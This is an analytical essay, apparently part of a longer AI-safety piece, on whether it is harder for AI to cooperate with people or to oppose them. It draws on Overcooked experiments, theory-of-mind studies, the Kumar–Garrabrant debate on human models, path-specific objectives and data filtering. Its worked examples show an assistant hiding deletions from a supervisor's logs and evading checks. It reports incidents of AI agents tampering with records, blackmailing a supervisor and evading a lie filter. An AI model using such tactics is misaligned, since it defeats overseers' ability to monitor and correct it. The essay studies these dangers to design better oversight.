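Carroll and colleagues tested whether cooperation requires a model of people. They built a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it. Each serving earns the team 20 points. Some agents practiced only with copies of themselves (self-play), and others with a small group of agents learning alongside them. A third kind practiced mainly with a human model, a program that imitated recordings of people. The researchers had 12 to 17 recorded games between people for each of five kitchens. They used half to make this model and half to make a second imitation for testing.

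The self-play agents scored very well with their copies but much worse with the second imitation. Agents that had practiced with the human model did much better than the self-play agents when paired with that imitation. A planning agent did well when the researchers gave it an exact model of its partner, but with an inexact one it often got stuck in loops and scored little or nothing.

Sixty people then cooked in all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. Teams with the human-model agent scored higher than teams with the other agents in three kitchens, and about as high as the best of the others in the remaining two. In some kitchens they also outscored pairs of people. But the advantage was smaller than with simulated partners. The researchers had also left out 41 games, some because the recordings were faulty and others because people were testing the agent or getting in its way instead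 of cooking. With those games restored, the lead over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The self-play agents seemed to fail because they had developed habits that people don't share. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one. They would wait for a person to deliver the soup from it while the person was filling the other.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) that an agent can avoid this without recordings of people. They trained 32 agents separately through self-play and kept three versions of each: one from before training, one from when it earned half its final score, and one from the end. They then trained a new agent to work with all 96. Its partners included incompetent players, middling ones and experts with different habits, so it had to adapt to each.

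In games with 114 people, this agent's teams delivered more soup than teams with any other agent, including one that had practiced with a human model. People also preferred it as a partner, though only narrowly over the human-model agent. When the researchers left the less skilled partners out of its training, deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated person and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner.

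The comparison somewhat disadvantaged models of humans, because Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen to build theirs from. But it shows that an agent can cooperate well without starting from data about people, by learning from a wide range of partners how to adjust to a new one as they play. This may itself involve modeling the partner, though only the habits that matter in a kitchen.

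Their method also requires a known, fixed reward, which in these kitchens is soup. A developer who asks for a faster orders page wants other things as well, and the assistant can't learn from practice with artificial partners that she needs the export button. The researchers acknowledge that their agents don't infer human preferences. For most real tasks, then, the structure of the game still makes it easier for an AI to oppose people than to help them, and this is a difference in the AI's ability.

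### How far oversight resembles a board game

An AI can use this advantage against its overseers only to the extent that oversight resembles a zero-sum game with fixed rules. Suppose a supervisor has time to read one of two logs each night, and a coding assistant that wants to hide a deletion can make it show up in only one of them. If the assistant picks the log at random, it will escape notice half the time without knowing anything about the supervisor. But if it has to hide ten deletions on separate nights, its chance of escaping every time is about 1 in 1,000. These odds also depend on the rules staying fixed, and the supervisor, unlike a chess player, has a large say in the rules. He can make time to read both logs, or withdraw the assistant's permission to delete anything.

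He can also choose which log to read by tossing a coin. Then even a perfect model of him won't help the assistant guess which one he'll read, and he doesn't have to understand the assistant to do this.

The rules of oversight are also partly secret, which makes it hard for an agent to practice against them. A chess program can play millions of games against itself because it has the full rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to guess what checks they faced, and they prepared for one that OpenAI had apparently never set up. Planning for the worst case is safe when the rules are known, but an agent that has to guess them may waste effort on a danger that doesn't exist.

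The two sides' interests are also not exactly opposed. The supervisor and the assistant may both want the orders page to load faster, and the supervisor also loses something if the work stops. An assistant that treated him purely as an enemy would hide a safe deletion that he would have approved if he had known about the backup.

Oversight most resembles a board game when software does the checking. A script that shuts an agent down follows fixed rules, even when the agent behaves suspiciously. An agent that can practice against a copy of the script may find a way around it without knowing anything about people. Practice helps less when a person is watching, because people change the rules in response to what they see.

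### What people reveal

People tell a helper things they would hide from an opponent. A developer explains to an assistant why she wants a change and corrects it when it misunderstands her. If she thought it was working against her, she would say less and perhaps mislead it.

Language models may depend heavily on such frankness. *Mind or Message?* (2026) reports on 160 negotiations between simulated agents whose real preferences the researchers knew. The agents almost always reached a deal, but they lost 20.5% of the value the two sides could have shared. In 76.6% of deals, they missed the best outcome on an issue where both wanted the same thing. They predicted their partner's stated beliefs more accurately than they recovered the hidden facts those beliefs were about. Their estimates of what a partner wanted also shifted when only their own stake had changed.

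A helper can rely largely on what a frank user says, whereas an opponent has to work out what a person is hiding. Agents like these would therefore struggle more against people who conceal things. But they also failed to notice where they and their partner agreed, a serious weakness in a helper.

People's ability to adapt adds to the difference, because it can make an opponent's knowledge of them outdated but can make up for what a helper doesn't know. Once the opponent in matching pennies notices that the AI always shows heads, she can switch to tails. The AI then drops from an average of 0.2 to a loss of 1 every round until it changes too. A partner who notices that the AI always presses the left button will start pressing left every time, and the AI's average rises from 0.9 to 1. Something like this happened in the Overcooked kitchens, where people learned to stay out of the way of inflexible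 self-play agents. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this is why those agents did less badly with people than with simulated partners.

All this makes it harder to use an AI against people who know it is working against them, but it does much less to limit an assistant they trust. After a year of working for the developer, the assistant will have learned what she is like from her own explanations, and she will keep explaining herself until she becomes suspicious. The difference therefore mostly affects how the ability can be used, and affects the ability itself only if an AI has to learn about people who have been on their guard from the start.

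### Thinking about what the other side thinks

When both sides adapt, each may gain by reasoning about the other's reasoning. Suppose that all week the assistant has left its traces in log A:

1. A supervisor who expects more of the same reads log A. He is using no theory of mind, only the record of what the assistant has done.
2. An assistant that foresees this switches to log B. This is first-order reasoning.
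3. A supervisor who foresees the switch reads log B. This is second-order reasoning.
4. An assistant that foresees that goes back to log A.

In this contest, each side does best by reasoning exactly one step further than the other. If the supervisor is at step 1 and the assistant reasons to step 4, it will put its traces where he is already looking. In cooperation, reasoning further doesn't change the answer. If the developer and the assistant have kept their notes in folder A all week, she will look there and expect the assistant to write there, and the assistant will expect her to expect that.

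de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, studied the value of such reasoning by having simulated agents that reasoned to different depths play four competitive games. They turned to trading in *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014). Traders have a shared interest in making a deal and opposed interests in its terms. First-order reasoning helped agents make better trades, and second-order agents did better still, because they also allowed for competition from other traders. Reasoning beyond the second order brought diminishing returns, which the researchers say agrees with findings from more abstract settings.

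Modeling others also helps when everyone has the same goal. *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind* (2020) reports simulations of teams of two, three and four agents, in which the researchers varied how many members reasoned about their teammates' goals. Each such agent made the team more effective, and several together improved it by more than the sum of their individual gains.

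van der Meulen and colleagues conclude from work of this kind that theory of mind is useful in competition and in cooperation, and most useful when a situation combines them. They also stress that it isn't always necessary. In cooperative counting tasks, partners had to think about each other to work out a routine. After that they could simply follow it, as long as the rules and the partner stayed the same. A statistical model that had learned from human play also did about as well in a negotiation game as an agent with an explicit theory of mind.

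Deeper reasoning about other minds can even do harm. Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, cites research by de Weerd and colleagues in which it helped in unpredictable negotiations but was a disadvantage in simpler ones. He proposes a model of when an agent in a conflict should think about other minds. In this model, the agent gains nothing from doing so if both sides have the same information, and may gain little if it can calculate a best strategy, as it can in matching pennies. The model is purely theoretical so far.

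Opposing a person who adapts is therefore somewhat harder than working with a familiar partner, because it takes deeper reasoning. The difference in the ability required is probably small. If reasoning beyond the second order ("she thinks that I think") adds little, an AI that can reason at the second order has most of the ability it needs to oppose someone, and a helper needs that same ability to clear up misunderstandings.

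### Many values or one weakness

A helper has to account for many of a person's values, while an opponent may need only one of her weaknesses. Suppose the assistant's plan for the orders page touches ten things the developer cares about, and the assistant has a 90% chance of being right about each. If these chances are independent, it will be right about all ten only 35% of the time. Now suppose she has ten weaknesses, any one of which would be enough to get past her, and a manipulator has only a 10% chance of finding each. If these chances are also independent, it will find at least one 65% of the time.

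People's weaknesses also vary less than their values do. Almost everyone gets tired, skims long reports and fears exposure, so a manipulator can start from general knowledge of people. Whether the developer needs the export button, by contrast, depends on her and her customers. The manipulator also doesn't have to understand the weakness it exploits. The model that learned to target users who liked red is an example.

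But the example is unfair to the helper, which doesn't need a perfect plan. On average it will get nine things out of ten right, and the developer can fix the tenth. The single weakness a manipulator exploits, however, has to be enough by itself. If a deletion has to pass five independent checks and the assistant can get past each one 60% of the time, it will get past all five only 8% of the time. The agent that pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code met two such checks, the maintainer's judgment and AISI's security software, and got past neither.

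Breadth thus makes an opponent more able to defeat a person who is the only safeguard. A company can reverse this advantage by requiring several different people or systems to approve an action, because the opponent then has to know a weakness in each of them. The company gains less if the checks share a weakness. For example, five supervisors who all skim the same summary provide little more protection than one.

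### Room for error

A helper that misunderstands can usually ask again. An assistant with a 60% chance of understanding a request on each attempt will understand it within three attempts about 94% of the time. A deceiver, however, has to get it right every time. If an assistant is hiding a deletion and has a 90% chance of answering each question without giving itself away, it will get through 20 questions only 12% of the time. To have even a 50% chance, it would need to be about 97% reliable on each question. This may be why Lee and Imuta found theory of mind more closely tied to keeping a lie going than to telling one.

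A long deception is harder than most help in one respect, because the deceiver may not get a second attempt after a mistake. This doesn't apply to every case. Some help allows no second attempt either, such as deleting a table that has no backup. A system that talks to thousands of people can fail to deceive most of them and still find some who believe it. Some deceptions also only have to work once. If an AI managed to copy itself to a computer its overseers didn't control, it might not care whether they found out the next day.

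Whether an AI would try to deceive people also depends on how much it would lose if caught. If it would lose nine times as much as it would gain by succeeding, it does better to attempt the deception only when it is more than 90% sure of success. This discourages attempts without making the AI less able to deceive. For overseers, that is a mixed blessing, because an AI that waits until it is confident makes few failed attempts, and people have learned most of what they know about such behavior from those failures.

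### What survives an explanation

Help usually still works after the helper explains it. The developer loses nothing by learning why the assistant recommended a backup, and may trust the advice more. Manipulation usually stops working once it is explained, because it exploits people's errors or ignorance in ways they would object to if they understood them. Three everyday cases show that this distinction isn't so simple.

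A friend planning a surprise party tells the guest that Saturday will be a quiet dinner. Telling her the truth on Friday would spoil the surprise, yet few people would call his lie manipulation. She will learn everything on Saturday and will probably be delighted. Whether a plan is manipulative depends on whether she would object once she understood it, so a plan can be acceptable even if revealing it too early would ruin it. The friend can still be wrong about her, since some people hate surprises.

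White lies are harder to judge. Someone who gives a friend an ugly vase may be glad of the false praise, or hurt to learn the truth. Even if a single lie is harmless, a habit of telling them may stop working once people know about it. A giver who learns that her friend praises every present will stop believing the praise, just as a developer will stop reading reviews from an assistant that praises all code.

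In hard bargaining, a seller keeps her lowest price secret because revealing it would cost her money. She can openly say that she has a lowest price and won't disclose it, and the policy still works. The buyer expects this and does the same with his highest offer. But if she invents a rival bidder, the lie works only while the buyer believes it, and he would have good reason to object.

An AI can also outmaneuver people in ways that still work when people know about them. In matching pennies, an AI that tosses a fair coin can tell its opponent so without doing any worse, but one that exploits her habit of showing heads would risk losing its advantage by telling her. A threat has to be disclosed to work, so Claude Opus 4 told the supervisor what it knew about his affair. A disabled off switch stays disabled when the supervisor finds out. Asking an AI to explain itself therefore tests for manipulation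 but can miss force and blackmail.

When an AI relies on deception, the need for secrecy makes opposing people harder, because the AI has to predict what they might discover and what they would conclude, in addition to everything it needed for the original lie. Overseers can also limit how an AI uses its abilities by requiring an explanation before they approve an action. Giving one takes an honest assistant little effort, but a dishonest one needs a second lie that agrees with the first.

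### Direct comparisons

These differences favor opposite sides, and the probabilities in the examples are invented, so arithmetic alone can't show which side has the advantage. A few experiments have compared how well various kinds of minds cooperate with how well they compete.

*Chimpanzees are more skilful in competitive than in cooperative cognitive tasks* (Hare and Tomasello, 2004) reports four experiments in which chimpanzees had to choose between objects or tell locations apart. They did better on both kinds of task when competing than when cooperating. This might suggest that understanding others is easier in a contest, but *Understanding of cooperative and competitive motives* (Herrmann, 2006) discusses a narrower explanation. Chimpanzees readily follow a person's gaze or pointing to a place, but they may not realize that the person is trying to tell them where the food is. If so,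 they would do badly with a helpful partner even if they understood people's goals equally well in both situations.

A later experiment with chimpanzees and bonobos had the opposite result. To cooperate, the apes had to make their choice visible to a partner whose view was partly blocked, and to compete they had to hide it. They did markedly better when cooperating, while children did better when competing. In the hide-and-seek experiment by Tsoi and colleagues, younger 4-year-olds and adults did better when cooperating. The results are mixed, so the details of the task seem to matter at least as much as whether the other player is a partner or a rival. This evidence would not transfer easily to an AI, since chimpanzees compete for food all their lives, while an assistant is trained to answer requests.

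Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) made the comparison with AI systems in *Belief Without Behavior*. Two agents meet in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One agent, called Marie, knows which box has the reward and has to guide the other agent either to that box or to the empty one. Over ten rounds, they communicate through movement, gaze and facial expression, and in three of the rounds they also speak. The same model plays both parts.

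The researchers tested 11 vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Whether Marie was helping or misleading made no significant difference to the outcome for any of them. But most did no better than chance at either, and several could hardly move the characters across the room, so their results are little evidence of which is harder. All 11 were open models with at most 15 billion parameters, and no people played the game for comparison. Some models showed less facial expression when competing, as if they were withholding information rather than giving false signals.

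The researchers' reference system provides a more informative result. It chooses actions using a hand-built module that represents what each character believes. The researchers ran it 50 times with the instruction to consider the other agent's beliefs and 50 times without it.

| Marie's aim | Without modeling the other agent | Modeling the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| To help him find the reward | He found it in 90% of trials | He found it in 84% of trials |
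| To keep him from finding it | He found it in 92% of trials | He chose the empty box in 70% of trials |

When Marie modeled the other agent, she succeeded in helping him in 42 of 50 trials and in misleading him in 35. The gap could easily be due to chance, and even if it is real it is not large, so it gives no reason to think that deceiving someone is much harder than helping him.

The results without modeling are more surprising. When Marie didn't consider what the other agent would think, she went toward the box with the reward, which she preferred, and he followed. This worked very well when she wanted to help him but disastrously when she wanted to mislead him. In this game, defeating someone took more knowledge of him than helping him did, because Marie's default behavior showed him where the reward was. Yan and colleagues had defined the conditions in a way that made this likely. An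 opponent that ignored the other agent but moved at random would presumably have left him to guess, and he would have been wrong about half the time, which is the same guarantee as in matching pennies. To mislead him more often than that, as she did in 70% of trials, Marie needed a model of what he would believe.

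## Whether an assistant can do without models of people, or use them for less

Marie had to model what the other agent would believe in order to mislead him more often than chance. This suggests making AI safer by building systems that don't model people at all. In their 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant urged safety researchers to work on such systems. They said most practical safety research was instead trying to have AI learn what people want from their words, actions and approval.

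### Audits by people the AI understands

Suppose a city wants an AI to design its mass transit system. The engineers aren't sure the AI is safe, so they first run it on data from invented cities. The designs look good and come with supporting arguments and figures. Should the city build one?

Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the risk of an AI passing off a bad design as a good one depends on whether it models people. People who ask an AI to design a transit system want one that works, but they approve whatever looks good to them after a limited check. An AI that knows only about transit has no special way to make a bad design look good, but one that also knows what reviewers approve of can satisfy them with a bad design whose faults are hidden, which may be easier to produce than a good one.

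An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of each AI's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. They also approve 20% of the bad designs from the AI that knows nothing about the reviewers, but 80% of the bad designs from the AI that has learned what they overlook. An approved design then has an 82% chance of being good if it comes from the first AI, but only 53% if it comes from the second.

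Keeping the AI ignorant of people doesn't completely solve the problem. If the engineers adjust it every time they find a flaw, they may end up with an AI whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure toward hidden flaws to be weaker than it would be in an AI that models its reviewers, because it acts only when the engineers make a change, while an AI that models its reviewers can aim for their approval throughout its work.

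They also admit that the example shows how hard it is to avoid human models, since the transit system is for people. A designer that knows nothing about commuters will put the stations in the wrong places. But it doesn't need to know what the reviewers overlook, so the argument about audits supports keeping an AI ignorant only of the people who check its work. Even that limits how well the AI can help them. A coding assistant that doesn't know which parts of a report its supervisor skips can't exploit his habit, but it also can't put the important part where he will see it.

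### What "close to manipulation" means

Kumar and Garrabrant's other main argument is that bugs may lead developers to build something slightly different from what they intended, so designs that closely resemble the intended one have to be safe too. They wrote that modeling people is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a system with an accurate model of people is only a small change away from one that uses the model to manipulate them. Similarly, a sign error in an AI's goal would do less harm if the goal were about solving puzzles than if it were about what people value.

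One reader thought this sounded like magical thinking. A police data scientist might want to predict which crimes will ever be solved, so that detectives can concentrate on those. The reader asked whether the data scientist should drop the project because such a program is too close to one that tries to commit the perfect crime.

The answer is surely no, for the reason given in premise 3. The program produces a probability for each crime but has no way to choose actions. A burglar could use its predictions, because they are equally true for him, but somebody would have to add the goal and the planning. An assistant already has goals and makes plans, so the objection is much weaker when the model of people is inside an assistant. But it does show that an accurate model of people isn't dangerous by itself.

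In 2021 Garrabrant discussed the proposal with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, and restated what he meant by closeness. His main worry had been that a system would slip from modeling people into manipulating them. He still thought this possible, but he now worried more that overseers who looked inside the system couldn't tell the two activities apart. He thought researchers might learn, with twenty years of hard work, to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models people for legitimate reasons from one that models them to manipulate them, so it would be easier to forbid all thinking about people than to forbid only the harmful kind.

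The police example doesn't refute this version, because the proposed program is a simple statistical formula that anyone can inspect. Language models are harder to inspect. Researchers can recover some of what a model assumes about its user, and have displayed it on a dashboard, but they can't tell from those assumptions alone what the model will use them for. In the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, signs that a user was vulnerable led some models to protect the user and others to exploit them. Still, "no hope" looks too pessimistic for today's systems, which often write out their plans. METR could read the Hugging Face agents' intention to tamper with records in the agents' reasoning.

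### Shah's reply

Shah argued that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task and much less on where its feedback comes from. An AI for physics needs to know little about people even if people train it, while an AI for marketing needs to know a lot no matter how it is trained.

Garrabrant replied that feedback also matters when people judge how an AI reached an answer, not only whether the answer is right. Judging someone's reasoning depends heavily on the particular judge, so the AI learns about its overseers from their feedback. Shah agreed and said he hadn't appreciated this before. He guessed, with numbers he admitted were invented, that such feedback might give a physics AI ten times as much information about people but a marketing AI only 1% more.

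Garrabrant saw this as a reason to look for ways to build AI without such feedback. Shah saw a drawback to doing so, because developers would have to give up close oversight of how the AI thinks, and he expected that oversight to make AI much safer. An AI that worked out how to reason without human guidance might also reason in ways that people couldn't follow. Garrabrant acknowledged this danger, but he thought the two risks were too different to compare with any confidence, and he wanted more work on the one that researchers had neglected.

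Shah also doubted that such an AI would stay ignorant of people. A science AI somewhat more intelligent than people probably couldn't carry out a plot against them if it knew nothing about them. But a far more intelligent one with goals of its own might want more resources, and would then have a reason to learn about the people who controlled those resources, which it could do quickly. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the approach forever.

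They disagreed less than this suggests. Both thought a plan based on AI without human models was unlikely to succeed, although Shah considered the usual approach more than a hundred times as likely to work. Both also thought that tasks involving people bring an AI closer to manipulation. Shah favored pushing AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

Developers have since done the opposite. The leading systems learn models of people from human writing, and companies sell these systems as assistants. The proposal attacks premise 1 by looking for useful work that doesn't require predicting people. Such work exists, and Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But an assistant needs a model of people to understand a developer's vague request. Nor is an AI safe just because it lacks such a model, since the agents that attacked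 Hugging Face did harm with plans that took little account of people.

The argument about audits has held up better over time. If an assistant knows the supervisor well, the company can add checks the assistant knows nothing about, such as hidden tests or a reviewer it has never dealt with.

### Giving no credit for influencing people

If an assistant has to model people, its designers can try to limit what it gains by influencing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe how to train an agent that gets no credit for results it achieves by changing certain things, such as a person's political beliefs. They call these things delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what an AI should want for them and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing them.

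In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Earns 1 | Earns 1 |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Earns 10 |
| Push the person | Person falls into the river, earns 0 | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. A path-specific objective changes the calculation as follows:

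1. The designers declare the person's position delicate and choose a default for it, here that the person stays on the path.
2. The agent scores each plan as if the delicate thing kept its default value, whatever the agent did. In this calculation the person still blocks the short path after the push, so pushing gains nothing.
3. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it.

If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short path. It still detects where people are and adapts, but it has no reason to move them.

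The method undermines premise 3. The agent can still predict how people will react, but it no longer benefits from choosing actions for their effect on anything the designers have declared delicate.

This could also make an assistant less helpful. In the earlier example of a risky plan, the plan went ahead with probability 0.3 if the assistant's message stated the risk and 0.9 if it didn't. Suppose the designers declare the user's beliefs delicate and make the honest message the default. Both messages now score 0.3 for the task-finisher, so it has no reason either to leave out the warning or to include it, and might drop it to shorten the message. The effect on the helper is worse, because both messages now score −1.2 for it and it loses its reason to warn her.

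Much of an assistant's help comes from changing what people believe. The designers would therefore have to reward it for informing people but not for manipulating them, a distinction they already found hard to specify. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

They also tested the method on a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on their recommendations come back more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. An ordinary system therefore gains by encouraging predictable tastes. Path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. But the drift continued, because good recommendations change people's interests even when the system has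 no incentive to change them, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

An agent without an incentive to influence people is safe only if its side effects on them are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. Their method also requires a map of what causes what, and a way to observe whatever the agent should have no incentive to influence. To apply it to the supervisor, designers would need a model of him good enough to estimate what he would have believed after a default message. The method therefore limits the use of human models but doesn't remove the need for them.

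### Removing selected knowledge

Developers can also try to keep a system from learning particular things. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing texts related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also strongly resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge, whereas several hundred steps or fewer can undo most safeguards added to a finished model.

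Knowledge of people would be much harder to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive language. What people believe and want comes up in almost everything they write, so a filter strict enough to remove it would leave a model very little to learn from.

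Facts about oversight are a better target, and removing them could weaken premise 4. A developer could filter out descriptions of its monitoring systems and published investigations of past incidents. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such use of filtering, because detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when somebody is watching. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to think that filtering could do little harm to a model's abilities. Removing cues tied to particular entities from the training text did not weaken the models' reasoning about facts, and the models made better use of the information in their prompts.

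But a model that uses its prompt well can get the missing facts from it. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could still use dangerous knowledge when it was in the prompt. An agent with internet access may look for such knowledge itself, and the Hugging Face agents had read the paper that described their benchmark. Filters may also miss some of the material they are meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes gained knowledge that seemed to be absent from their training data.

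Making a finished model forget something takes less compute than training a new one, but it can do more damage. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) tested two common methods on models that reason before answering. Both greatly reduced scores on difficult math and science questions, and one reduced them to zero. Information removed from the answers could also still appear in the written reasoning. In *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), methods that changed a model's parameters reduced its general reasoning ability in every test, although they weren't aimed at reasoning.

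Some methods may do less damage to a model's general ability. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added a step to an existing method and found no clear change on 13 measures of that ability. But the comparison was with the existing method, so it doesn't measure how much ability the model had already lost to that method. All these experiments also removed fairly narrow information. An understanding of people that draws on nearly everything a model has read would probably be harder to remove without damaging other abilities.

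Even a clean removal of an AI's models of people might not last, because a general reasoner could relearn them. If an AI can teach itself to repair a machine that nobody has built yet, it can probably teach itself to predict a supervisor, and it will have a reason to if the supervisor stands in the way of its goal. Switching off a part of the system that handles manipulation would fail too, because the rest could build a replacement.

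This objection is right about what a very capable system could eventually do, but the system would need evidence to relearn what was removed. An AI that starts without knowledge of its overseers has to read about them, ask questions or experiment, and all of these can leave traces. AISI's agent researched a project's maintainers before it put pressure on one of them. Removing knowledge could therefore give overseers a warning if they read the logs. The warning would be weaker with an assistant that talks to its supervisor every day, because it would get the evidence from ordinary work.

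### Training the disposition

Developers mostly leave the assistant's model of people intact and train the assistant not to use it against them. They accept that the assistant has the capacity to outmaneuver people and try to give it a disposition not to, so this approach doesn't challenge any of the five premises. It is appealing because the assistant can still use everything it knows about people to help them.

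Tice and colleagues compared this approach with removing data. They trained one model on ordinary text, another on text with most discussion of AI removed, and a third on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. All were the same size as O'Brien's models. The researchers then asked them 4,174 questions about what they would do as an AI assistant. Each question offered one acceptable action and one harmful action that would be useful for many goals, such as deceiving evaluators or avoiding shutdown. The researchers had written the invented documents to match some of the questions and kept the other questions as a check.

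| Training text | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, held-back questions | Average on seven ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 0.48 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 0.45 |

The researchers tested the models' abilities after a further stage of training had turned the models into assistants. When the researchers added the documents only near the end of the first stage, the average was 0.47.

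Adding good examples worked much better than removing talk of AI. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so the model trained on them had probably learned more about deception than the filtered one, but it chose harmful actions less often. The difference remained after the later training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with added documents made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

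These results measure disposition only in a very limited sense. The models were small, and choosing between two described actions is far easier than behaving well over a long task with real opportunities to deceive. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of the differences in ability may be due to chance. The added documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow harmful thing makes it behave badly in general.

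Training a model not to do something leaves it able to do it if its disposition later changes. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes earlier research on models that developers had trained to avoid toxic language. The internal features that promoted toxic language were largely still there, but small changes elsewhere in the models bypassed them. If manipulation works the same way, later training could bring it back. Williams and colleagues did something like this when they rewarded a safety-trained model for users' approval, and it learned to encourage users' harmful urges.

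Developers could also build a detector for thoughts about manipulating people and train the AI to avoid whatever triggers it. A detector that usually works seems feasible, but one that always works may be impossible. The AI might learn to manipulate people in ways the detector misses, as the booking assistant did when a filter caught its lies.

Garrabrant's worry about telling the two activities apart matters most for this approach, because developers have to check a disposition they can't observe directly. An assistant that predicts what will alarm the supervisor in order to tell him early may have internals much like those of one that does so to keep him calm. Developers can also test how an assistant behaves when it seems to have a chance to deceive him, but newer models are better at recognizing tests.
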